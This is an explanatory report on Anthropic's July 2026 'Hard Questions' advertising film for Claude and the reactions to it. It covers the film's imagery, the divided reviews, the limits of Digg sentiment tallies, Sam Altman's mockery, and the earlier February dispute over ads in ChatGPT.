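# Anthropic's "Hard Questions" Advertisement of July 2026 and the Reactions to It

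## What the advertisement shows and where it came from

"There's hope in hard questions" is a 90-second advertising film for Claude, the AI assistant made by the American company Anthropic. The company published it on 9 July 2026 and aired it on television during that summer's football World Cup. Over a montage of photographs, unnamed people voice their fears about artificial intelligence and then their hopes for it. The ad drew praise and ridicule within days. Nield (2026), in *Either 'profoundly beautiful' or 'dystopian marketing slop'*, reported that the public was divided, and Sam Altman, the head of Anthropic's rival OpenAI, wrote that he had thought the film was satire.

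### The two companies

Anthropic and OpenAI both build large language models, programs that learn from enormous amounts of text to answer questions, write, and do work such as programming. OpenAI's best-known product is ChatGPT, and Anthropic's is Claude. The two companies compete directly. Fortune (2026) reported that in a single week of February 2026, each released a new flagship model, and OpenAI also introduced a platform for AI agents (programs that do tasks on a user's behalf) to rival Anthropic's.

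Daniela Amodei founded Anthropic with her brother Dario, its chief executive, and five others. In a talk published by STVP (2024), Stanford's entrepreneurship programme, she said that all seven had left OpenAI together. She later told an audience at the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) that the founders were "running towards something versus running away from something", by which she meant an organisation with safety and responsibility at its centre. This is the founders' own account of why they left, and it has become a large part of how Anthropic presents itself.

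Anthropic said it ran the whole campaign because it is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter also names a public purpose. Its directors must weigh that purpose, but they have a good deal of room to decide how much it counts.

### The film in order

The film opens with a sharp piano note and a burning house. In *New Anthropic Ad Implies AI Could Kill Us All*, Landymore (2026) wrote that a viewer could mistake this opening for a public service announcement. A voice asks, "Can AI be trusted?", over what looks like surveillance footage of a crowd, with software scanning every face. Another voice asks, "Who's going to hit the brakes if we need to?" The film then cuts to a cemetery with hundreds of headstones.

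Landymore took that cut as acknowledging the fear that AI could kill everyone. That reading is natural, but it depends on the order of sound and picture. No speaker mentions death in the lines that journalists transcribed.

Fast Company Middle East's *Advertising isn't the answer to Anthropic's hard questions* quotes the longest run of the spoken lines. After the line about brakes, a speaker asks how to ensure that AI benefits "the majority of people". The staff of Creative Moment, a trade magazine, argued over that phrase in a meeting, since benefiting most people may not be the most moral aim. A speaker then asks what it means to work if AI ends up taking "like, almost all the jobs", as quoted in Marketing Brew's *Amid growing AI distrust, humanity takes a front seat in advertising*. The lines quoted in ContentGrip's *Anthropic's new Claude film bets on "hard questions" as a brand stance*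 include the blunter "Wait a minute, why do we have to have this stuff?"

The mood changes about halfway through, some 45 seconds in. Shots' *Anthropic prompts hope for the future* describes the piano continuing as the film speeds up and the images move to medicine and care, nature and education. Voices ask whether AI could help people stop feeling misunderstood, or help the speaker build more connections in the community or be "a better teacher and a better mom". One voice says that maybe AI will cure things that nobody is yet close to understanding.

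The hopes in the second half of the advertisement do not answer the fears in the first. Most of the fears concern society as a whole, such as who can stop the technology, who gains from it, and what happens to employment. Several of the hopes are about what AI might do for the person speaking, such as making them a better teacher.

If Orosa's account in *Anthropic Opens the Floor for the Public* follows the film's order, some worry continues into the second half, where a speaker says after the hopeful questions, "We don't want to lose the most beautiful parts of life." Near the end another asks, "What if we started to be more human again?" The last shot shows a person looking out to sea, and the film's title appears on the screen as its closing line.

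The film consists mostly of still photographs. In STALKR's *Anthropic Asks Some Hard Questions* (2026), the picture researchers who worked on it said they used candid snapshots of everyday life, photojournalism, and some images they called provocative. They did several rounds of research with the agency, and clearing the rights took extensive negotiation. The headstones and the burning house were selected through this long process, so they are unlikely to be filler. The reviewer in Creative Moment's *Anthropic asks the hard questions, but has it built your trust?* admired the stark vignettes set against black backgrounds and described the film as a collage of questions without answers.

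Published accounts differ on the running time. STALKR and Marketing Brew both give 90 seconds, ContentGrip gives two minutes, and Orosa's "90-minute" is plainly a slip. STALKR's figure deserves the most weight because the firm worked on the film. STALKR also calls it a "hero film", the trade's term for the main version of a campaign. Campaigns often have shorter versions too, so some television viewers may not have seen the full 90 seconds. The transcriptions also vary slightly, and some give the question as who will hit the brakes "if we really need to".

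Anthropic introduced the film as a chance to hear hopes and concerns "from people we've spoken with", but it did not name the speakers in its announcement or explain how it had chosen the lines. The hesitations, such as the "like" in the question about jobs, suggest recordings of unscripted talk, and Fast Company Middle East wrote of "what sounds like recordings". Even if every line is authentic, the advertiser chose to put the fears first and the hopes last, and chose which photograph would follow each sentence.

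### An advertisement without a demonstration

ContentGrip observed that the film makes no claims about what Claude can do. The film is brand advertising, which aims to shape how people see a company rather than show what a product does.

Wright (2026), in *Anthropic Says the House Is on Fire*, compared Anthropic's marketing with that of the Chinese company Alibaba, which introduced a model called Qwen3.8-Max on 3 August. Alibaba said that in one internal test the model had worked by itself for around 125 hours to reproduce an experiment from a research paper, starting from the paper alone and writing all the code. Customers with a similar task can check that performance claim by trying the model. The hard questions ad tells viewers nothing about Claude's speed, accuracy or price, and instead invites them to judge Anthropic's character.

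Many advertisements fall between these two extremes. Orosa pointed to OpenAI's "Time to Fly" campaign for Codex, its programming tool, which used testimonials from developers instead of technical specifications. Other technology companies were also making brand advertisements. Marketing Brew reported that in late July Meta released a 60-second film called "The Future is For Everyone", in which a narrator promises that the company is "doubling down" on people. Orosa attributed the trend to AI products becoming more alike in what they can do, so that trust and relatability now set them apart. This is a marketer's reading of two campaigns and would need evidence about how customers choose, but it explains why a company might pay for 90 seconds of airtime and leave its product out.

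### The makers and the earlier campaign

The advertising agency was Mother London. The credits published with Creative Salon's *Anthropic takes on AI's hardest questions* name Myles McAuliffe as director, Mother-Made as the production company and Initiative as the media agency, which plans and buys advertising space. They list the brand as Claude, not Anthropic, although the film spends little time on the product. Neither Anthropic nor Mother London responded to Fast Company Middle East's request for comment before publication.

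The film belongs to a longer campaign, also by Mother, under the slogan "Keep Thinking". That campaign began in September 2025 and was Anthropic's first paid advertising, according to State of Brand's *Anthropic Just Won Ad Age's Best B2B Campaign* (2026). Anthropic was already growing fast before the campaign. State of Brand put the company's annualised revenue (recent sales projected over a full year) at $4 billion in July 2025 and $30 billion by April 2026. These figures do not measure how much advertising contributed to growth after the campaign began.

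The first "Keep Thinking" film was closer to ordinary product advertising. It presented Claude as a tool for people with problems to solve, and Creative Bloq's *Claude's new ad is a refreshing take on AI branding* praised it for treating AI as an aid to human creativity, not a replacement. Like the hard questions ad, the film acknowledged a troubled present, but it offered AI as the remedy. A set of advertisements followed in February 2026, making fun of OpenAI's plan to put advertising into ChatGPT. They won Mother the Film Grand Prix at the Cannes Lions, the advertising industry's main festival, in June, shortly before the hard questions ad appeared, as Hall (2026) noted in *Mother's new Anthropic ad*.

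The cost of the 2026 film and its airtime is undocumented, though television time during a World Cup is expensive. The nearest thing to a figure concerns the earlier "Keep Thinking" campaign. Briefly's *Ad of the Day*, a news digest, called that campaign's launch a "multi-million dollar investment", with placements around major sports events, on streaming services and in print. This description is not evidence of what the hard questions ad cost.

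### What Anthropic said the film was for

Anthropic explained the advertisement in an announcement published the same day, *Inviting hard questions* (2026). The announcement begins with four questions: who decides the rules for AI, whether AI can give the reader's children a better future, whether it makes the world more dangerous, and whether it can help scientists cure diseases. The company wrote, "It's our job to address them."

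Anthropic argues that, as a public benefit corporation whose mission is to secure the benefits of advanced AI and reduce its risks, it must understand what the public hopes and fears in order to act in the public interest. It is therefore asking people to send in their hardest questions. The film is the most visible part of the Hard Questions initiative, which also draws on large surveys. The company has promised to report publicly on what it does in response.

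By Anthropic's account, the film lets the public hear its own concerns and sends people to a website where they can add more. Anthropic did not describe it as a way to sell Claude or improve the company's reputation. An advertisement can also do those things without its stated purpose being false, and the credits clearly identify Claude as the brand being advertised.

The announcement and the film emphasize somewhat different fears. In the announcement, Anthropic listed job loss, the devaluing of creative work, the loss of human agency (people's ability to think for themselves, connect with others and find meaning) and the danger of AI's capabilities falling into the wrong hands. It mentioned its research on aligning models with beneficial goals, but did not list the fear of an AI that nobody can stop. In the film, the question about brakes comes early and leads straight to the cemetery,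 which makes the film darker than the announcement suggests.

Trade coverage adds little independent evidence about the advertisement's purpose. Creative Salon reprinted Anthropic's announcement almost word for word, and The Stable, an advertising news site, paraphrased it closely. Many outlets carried the same explanation, but it originated with Anthropic.

Anthropic's website *There's hope in hard questions* has the same title as the film and is built around recordings that visitors can listen to. The company says its staff travelled across the United States to hear people's questions, concerns and hopes. One speaker, Kamille, is a substitute teacher and tattoo artist whose chronic illness took six years to identify. She wants to know whether AI will help speed up medical diagnosis. Fast Company Middle East described the voices as coming from around the world, which fits the company's surveys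 better than these recordings.

Kamille's question comes with a reason for asking it, which most of the film's lines lack. Her six years without a diagnosis explain why the technology interests her and what would count as a good answer. Each voice in the film lasts only a few seconds, so the viewer learns almost nothing about the speaker.

The website also has a prompt, "What's your hope for AI?", a link to the company's progress so far, and the slogan "Keep thinking". In its announcement, Anthropic directed people to the site to read others' questions and submit their own. Hall expected some submissions to be obscene and compared the exercise to opening a giant newspaper comments section. On the website, Anthropic also connects the campaign to its product, which it does not do in the film. It writes that it exists to answer the hardest questions about AI and builds Claude "so that people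 and organizations can answer their own."

### From release to ridicule

The film came out on Thursday 9 July 2026. The trade magazine Ad Age covered it the same day in *Anthropic invites the hard questions about AI in latest Claude campaign* (2026), and Hall's review followed on Friday. She found the film "pretty captivating", thought the upbeat ending was sensible, and scored it eight.

That weekend the advertisement ran during the World Cup quarter-final between Argentina and Switzerland. STALKR wrote that it aired extensively during the tournament, so it probably ran during other matches too. By Tuesday 14 July, Landymore had reported that it quickly drew criticism online, including a widely shared joke about the headstones and Altman's remark.

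The first published responses came from people who review advertising for a living, and the mockery that Landymore collected came after the film had reached a football audience. Television may have brought the film to viewers with less patience for this kind of advertisement. But the film had also been online since Thursday, and a post from someone as prominent as Altman can spread a joke without a quarter-final broadcast.

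Nield's report on the split in opinion appeared on 17 July. By 3 August the opening image was familiar enough that Wright used a house on fire to sum up Anthropic's message in a headline.

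## What "divided opinion" means and how far the reactions show it

A headline reporting that an advertisement has "divided opinion" can mean only that some people liked the film and others did not. It can mean, more strongly, that opinion was about evenly split. It can also suggest that the public as a whole was split, with the same disagreement among the millions who watched the film on television and never wrote about it.

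One admirer and one detractor are enough to show that some people liked an advertisement and others did not, which is probably true of every advertisement. Showing an even split requires counting opinions. To show that the public was split, the people counted must also resemble the public, and a good many of them must have a view. If nine in ten viewers had forgotten the "Hard Questions" ad by the end of the match, the remaining tenth could be evenly split without the country being divided about it.

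The published reactions prove that the ad had both admirers and detractors. They say very little about how many there were of each.

### Two comments and two headlines

The two phrases that made the dispute famous appeared in Nield's report for the technology site TechRadar, and he took both from YouTube comments. One commenter found the film "profoundly beautiful" and another called it "dystopian marketing slop". A journalist would choose strong comments like these over milder ones because they make better headlines. Two comments cannot show how many people agreed with either or held a view in between.

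TechRadar gave the article two titles. It wrote that the ad "has divided opinion" in the title for link previews on social networks, but that the ad is "getting widely blasted" in the browser-tab title and the page's address. These claims differ because a widely blasted ad has far more detractors than admirers, or at least far louder ones. Publishers often write several titles for one article, so the mismatch doesn't necessarily mean that anyone changed their mind. Both titles cover the same comments, which aren't enough to show which title is right. The page's short description, which mentions "a rough reaction to 'hard questions'", is closer to the hostile title.

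### Reviewers and commenters

The reactions varied by where they appeared, which is a clearer pattern than the word "divided" suggests. People who write about advertising for a living mostly liked the film, while the quoted comments from Instagram and X were much harsher.

Hall's review for the trade site More About Advertising came out before the press reported any mockery, so ridicule could not have swayed her. Her score of 8 is on the site's "creative scale", which rates the work as advertising, not whether viewers should believe it. She was less sure about the campaign than about the film, and wrote that the public might keep asking questions for years or might get fed up with thinking about AI and accept whatever the technology companies offered. The trade site shots also called the film "thought-provoking", but in a news item announcing it, not a scored review.

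Trade publications still praised the film after it was mocked. Creative Salon's *work of the week 16th july 2026* (2026) put it at the top of its selection of the week's best work. The write-up credits the campaign with highlighting how Claude's makers track their progress, which fits Anthropic's announcement better than the film. Writing for an Italian trade site in August, Ferri (*Claude vende i dubbi sull'intelligenza artificiale*, 2026) had reservations but called the film a courageous choice for giving up the usual talk of all-powerful technology.

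STALKR, the firm that found many of the photographs, wrote on 14 July that the film had won "widespread acclaim", the same day Landymore's account of the online criticism came out. STALKR has an obvious interest in the film's success, and its evidence is uneven. First place in Ad Age's list of the top five creative campaigns is real praise from a trade magazine. STALKR also cites features in two trade publications and an article in *The Atlantic* "examining" the commercial, but examining a commercial does not imply approval of it.

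One of the X posts that Landymore reproduced turned the film's opening question around and asked whether Anthropic can be trusted. Jeff Beer, in Fast Company Middle East, quoted an Instagram commenter who accused the film of trying to "dupe people in its slick messaging" and called the gloom of its first half Claude's business model. Two other critics were Sam Altman, who made the remark about satire, and Rob Bensinger, who has long worked on the dangers of AI. Each of these reactions is one person's opinion, however many people read it.

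Some of this disagreement may be smaller than it looks. The Instagram commenter who felt duped also called the messaging slick, which is close to what the trade reviewers admired. A viewer could agree with both Hall's 8 and the Instagram comment, thinking that the film is well made and that Anthropic has no business making it.

Beer argued that the negative reaction "is not based in the ad itself" but comes from anger at AI companies over layoffs and data centres. That fits the post about whether Anthropic can be trusted, which could have appeared under any of the company's advertisements, but not the widely shared joke about the headstones, which depends on one image and how briefly it stays on screen. Some of the hostile comments are therefore about the film, some about the company and some about AI in general, and a simple count would not separate them. National polls on AI do not help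 either, because they measure opinions of the technology, not of this advertisement.

### What the Digg tallies are worth

Digg, a website that gathers links and discussion about the news, published automated tallies of reactions to the ad. Three of them show how little one can conclude from such numbers.

| Visible reactions | Share counted as positive | Margin of error, if the sample were random | Effect of one misfiled reaction |
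|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 34.2% | about 9 points | 1 point |
| 16 | 48.5% | about 24 points | about 6 points |
| 13 | 16.7% | about 20 points | about 8 points |

The standard formula for the margin of error is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share of positive reactions and n is the number of reactions. For the largest tally this is 1.96 × √(0.342 × 0.658/100), or about 9 percentage points. Across many random samples of that size, the true share would fall within the margin of the sample's share about 95 times in 100.

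Even if all three tallies were random samples, the differences between them could easily be chance, because a true figure of around 30 percent would fit all three. The tally of 16 is almost evenly split and the tally of 13 is heavily one-sided, but neither result alone is a safe basis for a conclusion about wider opinion. The range for the tally of 16 runs from 24 to 73 percent, and for the tally of 13 it runs from below zero to 37 percent. A percentage below zero is impossible and appears here only because the formula breaks down with so few cases.

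The percentages also can't be simple counts out of the totals Digg displays. 34.2 percent of 100 would be 34.2 people, and no whole number out of 16 gives 48.5 percent, nor does any out of 13 give 16.7 percent. Digg's software must have given some reactions more weight than others, scored them by degree, or used a different total from the one displayed. Any of these could be reasonable, but the formula for the margin of error assumes a plain count, so the margins in the table are not strictly justified.

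The labels are unreliable too. One of the tallies lists condemnation of the ad under "Positive Read". Software that sorts opinions by tone often misclassifies sarcasm, and much of the response to this film was sarcastic. In a tally of 13, one misclassified reaction changes the result by almost 8 percentage points. The share of positive reactions also doesn't show what everyone else thought, since the other reactions might be neutral or just questions.

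All of this matters much less than the fact that the people in Digg's tallies chose to comment publicly. That makes them a self-selected sample, unlike a random sample, in which chance decides who gets asked. People who choose to speak may not resemble those who stay quiet. Someone who felt insulted by the film may be more likely to post about it than someone who mildly enjoyed it. The bias could also favor positive reactions, for example under a video on a company's own channel, where its admirers are more likely to gather.

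Even a small difference in willingness to post can have a large effect. Suppose that every viewer either liked or disliked the film, and that 34.2 percent of the reactions are positive. If people who disliked it were twice as likely to post, the true share who liked it would be about 51 percent. If people who liked it were twice as likely to post, the true share would be about 21 percent. The same tally fits both an even split and a film that four in five viewers disliked, and nothing in it shows which way the bias ran. Collecting ten thousand reactions of the same kind would cut the margin of error to about one point but would not narrow the range of 21 to 51 percent.

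### The audience that did not comment

The sports-media site Awful Announcing reported that the quarter-final between Argentina and Switzerland averaged 29.95 million viewers in the United States across English and Spanish broadcasts. The three Digg tallies contain 129 reactions in total, or roughly one for every 230,000 viewers.

The main weakness of the 129 is how they came to be included, not their small share of an audience of 30 million. A random sample of a thousand people can describe an audience that large quite well, because its accuracy depends on its own size and hardly at all on the size of the population.

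The 29.95 million is an average over the whole match, and fewer people may have seen the ad because many viewers leave the room or pick up their phones during a commercial break. Coverage of the ad also does not establish which broadcasts carried it, and a large part of the audience was watching in Spanish. Telemundo Deportes' *FIFA World Cup 2026™ Quarterfinals on Telemundo and Peacock* (2026) put the Spanish-language audience at an average of 10.4 million across the four quarter-finals, about two fifths of the total that Awful Announcing gave. The quoted comments are in English, and if the ad ran on the Spanish-language broadcasts, nobody has reported what those viewers thought of it.

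### The missing audience test

No poll, audience test or viewer count for the film appears to be public. Anthropic or Mother London may have tested it privately before buying World Cup airtime.

For *The Best of the World Cup 2026*, the ad-testing company System1 showed commercials to nationally representative audiences and gave each a rating of up to 5.9 stars. The list includes a Brazilian commercial for Google's Gemini, an AI product, which scored 3.1, but not the hard questions ad. Its absence proves little, because the list seems to contain only the better performers. System1 wrote that most sports-sponsorship ads score in the low twos, yet no rating on the list is below 3.0. The hard questions ad may have scored badly, or System1 may never have tested it.

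*2026 FIFA World Cup Top Commercials*, by the measurement company iSpot, uses data from 83 million smart televisions and set-top boxes to estimate how often households saw each ad. iSpot also runs surveys that score an ad's likeability from 1 to 950, with a recent norm of 609, and sort respondents' own comments into 57 emotional reactions, including "Dishonest". That category would be especially useful here because it comes close to the main accusation against Anthropic. In 2025 iSpot tested "Problems", a 30-second film from Anthropic's first "Keep Thinking" campaign, on Americans aged 16 to 49, who responded mainly to how it looked. A similar test of the 2026 film would be routine, though it should include people over 49.

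EDO's *2026 FIFA World Cup* (2026) has the widest coverage, ranking all 1,248 ads that aired during the tournament by how much each prompted consumers to act. Its public summary does not mention Anthropic. A high rank would not have shown that people liked Anthropic's ad, since a viewer who looks up an ad to make fun of it may count as engaged. The index is also hard to interpret. EDO scored four of the leading ads at 796, 267, 170 and 140 times the average. These scores add up to 1,373 times the average, but if "average" meant the ordinary mean, all 1,248 ads together would total only 1,248 times the average.

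Even a good likeability score would not show whether the film divided people, because an average does not show how widely the answers vary. If half the audience gives a film nine out of ten and the other half gives it one, the average is five, the same as if everybody gives it five. Only the first audience is divided, so anyone testing for division would have to publish the whole distribution of answers.

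Such a test could start with about 2,000 American adults chosen at random. Half would watch the full film, and the other half would watch a different commercial of the same length, perhaps one of Anthropic's own. The researchers would not tell anyone beforehand that the film was controversial. They would ask how much people liked what they saw, on a scale with a neutral midpoint, and ask separately whether they found it honest and whether they trusted the company. With a thousand people in each group, the margin of error would be about 3 points on each answer and about 4 points on the difference between the groups. That difference would help show whether the film changed anyone's view of Anthropic or whether people held their view before watching, as Beer supposed. The survey should also ask who had already seen the film or the jokes about it, since many people will by now have seen the jokes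 first.

If about 45 percent liked the film and 45 percent disliked it, TechRadar's "divided opinion" would be right in every sense. If 20 percent liked it and 70 percent disliked it, "widely blasted" would be the better headline. If 15 percent liked it, 15 percent disliked it and 70 percent had no strong feelings, the dispute would have been mostly among people who post about advertisements.

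## Sam Altman's comment and the rivalry behind it

Sam Altman commented on the hard questions ad on X, writing "i thought this was satire", and Landymore quoted him the next day. X encodes the time of posting in each post's identification number, which dates the comment to the evening of Monday 13 July 2026 in the United States, four days after Anthropic released the film. The identification numbers also show that Altman posted about 40 minutes before the widely shared joke about the headstones appeared, so he was not repeating that joke.

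Satirists exaggerate a manner until it looks ridiculous, so someone who says he took a sincere film for satire means that it already looks exaggerated. The manner here is that of Anthropic, which builds AI and talks gravely about how dangerous AI is. Landymore made much the same point at greater length, writing that Anthropic was "putting on its most concerned face" to convince people that it was the good company in the industry. He called the ad "Anthropic in a nutshell".

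Altman did not say that anything in the film was untrue or that its questions were bad. He may not have mistaken it for satire, since people often say they thought something was satire when they find it absurd. But a viewer would have had reason to expect satire from Anthropic, because in February the company had run a satirical campaign, made by the same agency, that targeted OpenAI.

Nield put the remark at the top of his TechRadar report, *I thought it was satire*, but cautioned that Altman is "not the most neutral of observers". He also noted that Dario Amodei used to be OpenAI's vice president of research. Anthropic is not known to have replied to the remark.

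### Four films about advertising

The February quarrel goes back to 16 January 2026, when OpenAI announced that it would test advertising in ChatGPT. *Anthropic is going after ChatGPT in a buzzy new ad campaign* (Carroll, 2026) reported that logged-in American adults on the free or $8-a-month version would see ads at the bottom of an answer when there was a relevant sponsor. OpenAI would label the ads and keep them separate from the answer, and users could dismiss an ad or find out why they were seeing it. According to PPC Land's *Sam Altman calls Anthropic's Super Bowl ads dishonest in live interview*, separate AI systems would first judge whether the user seemed to want to buy something.

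On Wednesday 4 February, Anthropic released its campaign, "A Time and a Place", four short films directed by Jeff Low in which human actors play the chatbot. In one, a man asks his therapist how to talk to his mother. The therapist gives advice that almost sounds helpful and then, without changing expression, recommends a dating site for younger men who want to meet older women. In another, a skinny man doing a pull-up asks a trainer how to get a six-pack, and the trainer tries to sell him insoles that will make him an inch taller. In the other two, a teacher stops reassuring a student about an essay to push jewellery discounts, and a mentor who has been encouraging a nervous entrepreneur suggests a payday loan.

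Each film opens with one word on the screen, either "Betrayal", "Violation", "Deception" or "Treachery", according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI is hoppin' mad about Anthropic's new Super Bowl TV ads* (2026). All four end with the line "Ads are coming to AI. But not to Claude." Anthropic planned a 30-second spot during the Super Bowl that Sunday and a 60-second one before kick-off. Carroll put the price of a game-day ad at around $8 million.

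The films don't name OpenAI, but they are almost certainly about it. The pull-up scene refers to an advertisement OpenAI ran the year before. The makers wrote in *A Time and a Place*, the campaign's entry for a British design and advertising award from D&AD, that the films showed "just how unfunny our competitor's motives really are". Anthropic described the campaign more mildly, saying it was meant to reinforce its commitment to keeping Claude free of ads (Roche, 2026, *OpenAI's Sam Altman Criticizes Anthropic over Claude Advertising Campaign*).

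### The promise to keep Claude free of ads

Anthropic published that commitment in *Claude is a space to think* on the same day as the films. The company promised that users would not see sponsored links beside their conversations, that advertisers would not influence Claude's answers, and that the answers would not contain product placements users had not asked for.

Anthropic's reasons went beyond the jokes. People tell a chatbot more than they would type into a search engine, and Anthropic said its own analysis had found that an appreciable share of conversations with Claude were sensitive or deeply personal. In its example, a user mentions trouble sleeping. An assistant with no advertisers would look for the most likely cause, but one with advertisers would also have a reason to look for something to sell, and the user might not be able to tell which reason was behind a recommendation.

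Anthropic also objected to ads that appear separately in the chat window, the kind OpenAI had actually announced. It argued that such ads earn more the longer people stay and the more often they return, while the most useful conversation may be a short one. It added that advertising tends to spread once a company's revenue targets depend on it.

The announcement is more cautious than the films in other ways. Anthropic acknowledged that ads users choose to see might avoid some of these problems, and that other companies "might reasonably reach different conclusions". That is hard to reconcile with calling the alternative "Betrayal". The promise also doesn't rule out a later change. Anthropic wrote that if it needed to revisit the policy, it would be "transparent about our reasons for doing so".

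### Altman's February reply

Altman replied on X the same day, in about 400 words. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reproduced the post in *AI 154 Claw Your Way to the Top*, an issue of his AI newsletter, and argued with it almost line by line.

Altman said that the ads were funny and that he had laughed, but he called them "so clearly dishonest". He wrote that OpenAI's most important advertising principle ruled out exactly what they showed, and that the company "would obviously never run ads in the way Anthropic depicts them" because its users would reject them. He accused Anthropic of "doublespeak" for using a deceptive ad to criticise deceptive ads that did not exist.

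Altman used the rest of the post to defend advertising as a way to give AI to people who can't pay for it. He claimed that more people used ChatGPT for free in Texas than used Claude in the whole United States, and that Anthropic served "an expensive product to rich people". He also said that Anthropic wanted to control what people do with AI, called it "authoritarian", and finished with good news about OpenAI's Codex. Kate Rouch, OpenAI's chief marketing officer, wrote in her own post, "Real betrayal isn't ads. It's control." The next day Altman repeated the charge of deception in a live interview on the technology talk show TBPN.

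Altman had a point about the films. They show a chatbot slipping a sales pitch into its advice, in the same voice, whereas OpenAI had said that its ads would be labeled and appear below the answer. A viewer who had not read OpenAI's announcement could easily think the ads would be part of the advice. Mowshowitz accepted this, and he thought less of Anthropic because the campaign, though fair by the standards of a Super Bowl commercial, fell short of his own standards for honesty.

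The scene did have some basis, though. PPC Land recalled a December 2025 report in the technology publication The Information that OpenAI employees had considered giving sponsored information preference in ChatGPT's answers. But the ads that later appeared in ChatGPT were not like those in the films. Mowshowitz, in *AI 155 Welcome to Recursive Self Improvement*, found them more clearly labelled than ads on Instagram or Google, provided that OpenAI kept them at the end of the answer. He also recalled that Google's ads were clearly labelled long ago.

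So Altman was right about the format, at least at the start. But his principle does not address the argument in Anthropic's written announcement, which was about what advertising does to a company over several years. The reason he gave for the principle makes it easier to believe, because a company that expects to lose users if it puts sales pitches in its answers has a strong interest in keeping them out. However, that interest protects only against changes that users would notice and resent, and they might not react to a slow drift.

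Altman's remarks about Anthropic were weaker. Mowshowitz pointed out that Claude's standard subscription cost $20 a month, which people who aren't rich can afford, and that Anthropic and OpenAI restrict ordinary users to about the same degree. Even if Altman's comparison with Texas is correct, it has no bearing on whether the films were honest.

### Advice for a market leader, and a prize

Scott Galloway, a marketing professor, thought Altman should not have written the post at all. "When you're the market leader … you don't reference the competition," he said on his podcast (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Scott Galloway on why that Anthropic Super Bowl ad*). He thought Altman could have complimented the ad and left it there, and that by writing an essay Altman sounded defensive and told the public that Anthropic was a serious threat.

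Galloway said that Hertz never mentioned Avis and Coke never mentioned Pepsi. He was wrong about Hertz, which answered Avis by name in a famous 1966 campaign. Still, his advice fits what the makers of the February films wanted. In their entry for another award, Creative Circle's *Claude* (2026), they wrote that they had launched before the Super Bowl "to dominate a multi-day news cycle". Altman's angry reply gave journalists a second story before the game.

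The hostility continued after the campaign. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei refused to hold hands* that the two men would not join hands at an AI summit later that month.

On 26 June the Cannes festival gave Mother London its Film Grand Prix, according to Cannes Lions' *Final winners announced for Glass* (2026). The prize was for two of the four films, the ones about the six-pack and the mother, and a third won a gold Lion. The jury chair, Pelle Sjoenell, compared the campaign to "corporate aikido", as shots' *Cannes Lions 2026* (2026) reports. In aikido a fighter turns an opponent's force against him, as the campaign did with OpenAI's own announcement. The campaign also won five D&AD pencils and, according to the Clio Awards' *A Time And A Place* (2026), a silver for copywriting.

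In the remarks quoted by shots, Sjoenell praised the films' wit, craft and detail. The Grand Prix shows that the advertising trade still thought highly of the films despite Altman's attack. It doesn't settle whether he was right to call them dishonest, because a jury can admire all of these qualities in an ad that misleads people.

### Four hundred words and five

Altman's two replies differ in length and in whether they can be checked. In February he made claims about OpenAI's plans, Claude's price and the number of people in Texas, which others could check, and Mowshowitz went through them. In July he said he had thought the film was satire, which nobody can disprove.

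The February films ridiculed a specific OpenAI plan that had not yet gone into effect, and Altman could reply that they misrepresented it. The hard questions ad makes no claim about OpenAI and does not compare chatbots. That difference alone could explain why his first reply was long and the second short. No source reports that Altman had taken Galloway's advice or that he regretted the first post.

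The July remark only partly follows that advice. It is short, but it is not a compliment, and it drew attention to a competitor's film. By then it was also less clear which company led the market, so a rule for market leaders gave little guidance to either. In February Galloway had predicted that Anthropic would be worth more than OpenAI within a year, and in July Landymore called it the world's most valuable AI startup. The day before Altman's joke, the technology analyst Benedict Evans wrote that the two companies' newest models were "roughly at par", describing a fortnight in which Anthropic had led and OpenAI had caught up (Evans (2026), *12 July 2026*).

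### What a rival's mockery is worth

The OpenAI head's laughter at the film is evidence that it failed only to the extent that he would have been less likely to laugh at a successful one.

Suppose, for illustration, that an advertisement is as likely to have failed as to have succeeded. A neutral critic mocks 60 percent of failed advertisements and 10 percent of successful ones. If he mocks this one, the chance that it failed rises from 50 percent to 0.6/(0.6 + 0.1), or about 86 percent. A competitor also mocks 60 percent of the failures, but he has reasons to criticize good work too, and mocks 40 percent of the successes. If he mocks this one, the chance that it failed rises only to 60 percent. If he would mock anything his rival made, the chance stays at 50 percent.

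Nobody knows the real percentages for Altman. In February, he publicly attacked an Anthropic campaign that later won the highest film prize in advertising. One case can't establish a rate, but it shows that he doesn't criticize only work that other people think is bad.

A rival's anger doesn't prove that an ad succeeded, just as a rival's laughter doesn't prove that it failed. Lichtenberg wrote that Altman's long post made it evident that the February ad was effective, and people often say that if an ad annoys a competitor, it must be working. But a competitor may also be annoyed because the ad is unfair.

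Altman would gain if people thought the film ridiculous, but that doesn't make his joke wrong. Anyone can watch the film and decide whether the burning house and the headstones look like a parody of Anthropic. Landymore, who has no AI company to promote, describes the film in terms close to Altman's.

Anthropic's account of itself calls for the same skepticism. The company told the public that conversations with an AI are no place for advertising, but it earns its money from business contracts and subscriptions. Giving up advertising therefore costs it less than it would cost OpenAI, which has hundreds of millions of nonpaying users. Anthropic says it ran the hard questions ad because it wants to hear the public's worries and act on them, which is also the explanation that flatters it most. As with Altman's joke, that is a reason to look for other evidence, but it doesn't show that the explanation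 is false.

Altman and Anthropic were more believable when they said things that did not help them. Altman had no commercial reason to admit that the February films made him laugh, and Anthropic had none to write that a competitor might reasonably choose to carry ads. Anthropic wrote this in the same week that it paid to tell a Super Bowl audience otherwise.

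## Whether the frightening images inform or manipulate

Altman joked about how the film looked, but other critics made the more serious complaint that Anthropic was frightening people to win them over. The technology commentator Brian Roemmele argued that the graves exploit mortality salience, the supposed effect of reminders of death on people's attitudes. He called this effect "one of the most robust findings" in social psychology.

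Frightening people isn't dishonest in itself. A photograph of a diseased lung may scare a smoker and also tell him something true. Whether the "Hard Questions" ad informs or manipulates depends on what viewers are made to fear, how well the ad supports that fear, and what they can do in response.

### The parts of a fear appeal

Psychologists call a message of this kind a fear appeal. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) defined it as a message that tries to arouse fear by stressing the harm that will come to people who ignore its recommendations. The threat should be severe, and the audience should feel exposed to it. One message about breast cancer told women that one in fourteen of them would develop the disease, and a stronger version added, "You also run that risk!" A fear appeal should also persuade people that they can take the recommended action and that it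 will help, which researchers call efficacy.

The film makes the dangers look severe, with a house on fire, a cemetery, and a speaker who imagines AI taking almost all the jobs. It does less to make viewers feel personally at risk, because nobody tells them that they are. The question about work comes closest, because most viewers have a job or depend on someone who does.

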